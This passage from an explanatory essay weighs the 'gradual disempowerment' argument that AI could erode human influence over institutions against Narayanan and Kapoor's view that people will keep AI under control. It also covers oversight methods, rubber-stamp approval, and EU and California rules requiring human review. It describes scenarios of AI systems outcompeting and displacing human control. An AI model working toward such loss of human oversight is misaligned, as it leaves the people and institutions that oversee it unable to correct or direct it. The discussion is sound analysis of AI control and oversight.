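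Coding records are weak evidence about more personal decisions. In a British trial of 2,302 people published in 2025, some participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Three-quarters of them later said they had followed its advice. They may have exaggerated, and some of the advice may have matched what they already planned to do, but the trial didn't require them to follow it.

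### Losing influence without making a decision

People could also lose authority because institutions stop needing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI trying to seize power. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The economy, governments and culture broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
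2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they can't work without human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and thought, institutions will have less reason to serve people, and people will have less power to make them.
4. AI may also be more effective at pursuing the harmful things that institutions already reward.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others, as when a company spends its profits on changing the law.
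6. People may end up unable to command resources or influence what happens.

Premise 2 is the most original part. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American economic output, and about 60 percent of output pays for labour. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Governments also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. A government that lived mainly on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, and might be less willing to listen to them.

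People might not notice at first that they are losing control, because they could be getting richer. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units while the share people control falls from 70 to 10 percent. They now have 100 units to spend instead of 70, so they are 43 percent better off, but AI systems direct the other 900. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI outbids people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs, much as Moravec feared.

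Competition pushes companies to give up close human oversight even when they have no deadline to meet, as in the example of the two trading firms. Kulveit and colleagues add that people and firms will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. This strengthens the delegation argument, because fewer people could then tell whether a machine's decisions were good.

Oil-producing countries are a rough test of what happens when a government depends less on its taxpayers. Some governments that live on oil revenue, such as Saudi Arabia's, give their citizens little say. But Norway was already a democracy when it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive. The test is incomplete because both countries still need people to work as officials, police officers and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues imagine AI doing those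 jobs too.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If AI stopped improving when it could do half of all jobs, workers in the other half could still strike, and their employers would still need them.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption and control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control. In Knight Columbia's *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays before new AI methods become useful products and before those products are widely adopted.

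They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. They listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on statistical methods that were decades old. More complex methods can fail in ways that testers don't anticipate. Epic, a medical software company, sold a program for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program had looked accurate in testing but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it had seemed to predict sepsis partly because it used the decisions of doctors who already suspected it.

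Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish having access to AI from relying on it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they add that about 12 percent of American doctors in 2024 asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent a year earlier. They argue that malpractice law and professional codes discourage doctors from handing over the decision itself.

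These figures are old, and programmers have since adopted AI much faster, as they did at the company that He and colleagues studied. But programmers can usually test a change and undo it, and a surgeon can't. Hospitals and courts could therefore still adopt AI slowly.

Like Anthropic, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the value of having a person approve every action an AI takes. They write that the person either becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses to a competitor with a less safe system. They prefer regular audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens, automatic stops, strict limits on what a system can access, and actions that people can reverse. They expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and keeping it under control.

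They think that companies will mostly want this control because badly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the leader. Cruise moved faster, lost its licence after safety problems and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

### How do the two sides answer each other?

Kulveit and colleagues are worried about AI that works well, so the example of self-driving cars doesn't answer them. A robot taxi that never crashes still replaces its driver, who can no longer go on strike. Kulveit and colleagues say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

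Narayanan and Kapoor answer the claim about competition by pointing out that American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators once competed by neglecting safety too, until regulators made them bear the costs. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that companies made rich by AI can use their money to influence the regulators, and that governments that depend on those companies for revenue have less reason to resist.

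Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media is a difficult case for them. Companies competed to make their feeds more absorbing, and regulators acted slowly, partly because nobody could easily prove which harms the feeds had caused. If governments gradually stopped needing their citizens, the citizens' loss of influence would be at least as hard to prove because, unlike after a car crash, investigators would have no single event to examine.

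Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's related idea that many smaller AI-related harms could add up to a catastrophe. They consider such risks extremely serious but unlikely to threaten human existence. They also decline to predict what will follow the advanced AI their essay describes, because people at the start of the Industrial Revolution couldn't have predicted electricity. AI that can do all human work may come after that, so both sides could be right about different periods.

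*AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops very quickly, suggests that this period could arrive soon. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. But *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement published in Asterisk in November 2025, says both groups agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that AI would no longer be a normal technology if, within the next decade, companies deployed systems that could do virtually everything as well as top human experts, but faster and more cheaply.

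The dispute depends largely on whether AI can also take over the work of controlling AI. In Claude Code's auto mode, software now approves actions that people used to approve, which shows that AI can do some of this work. People still reject many of the agent's plans and decide what they want it to build.

### Does a legally required reviewer decide anything?

A law can keep a decision with people even when a company would save money by automating it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it. Organisations that use such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

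The EU has postponed these obligations until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even once they apply, an overseer who can reverse a decision may never do so.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions that rely solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied it to SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, even when the lender issues the refusal.

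In September 2026, California banned employers from letting AI alone decide to fire someone, which raises the same question. If the ban is read literally, a manager who confirms every dismissal without looking at the file has taken part in the decision. Suppose software proposes 100 dismissals, ten of them unjustified. A manager who approves 97 can save at most three of those ten employees. A manager who spotted unjustified dismissals as rarely as Anthropic's testers spotted dangerous commands would save one or two. The law's effect therefore depends on how carefully managers check, though a manager who knows the employees may well take more care.

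In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people generally can't do what these policies expect. He also warned that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable, because officials can point to the human reviewer instead of fixing the software.

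Inspectors can test whether a reviewer is really deciding. Airport security services insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. An employer could similarly add invented dismissal cases with obvious errors to a manager's caseload and count how many the manager rejects. Or it could have the manager record a decision before seeing the software's recommendation, which *Trusting the Tool* says reduces over-reliance. Some employers would resist this because it would take longer, and they bought the software to save time.

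The reviewer must also be free to disagree. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that many managers will choose the easier option if their employer lets them approve a dismissal with one click but makes them write a page to refuse it.
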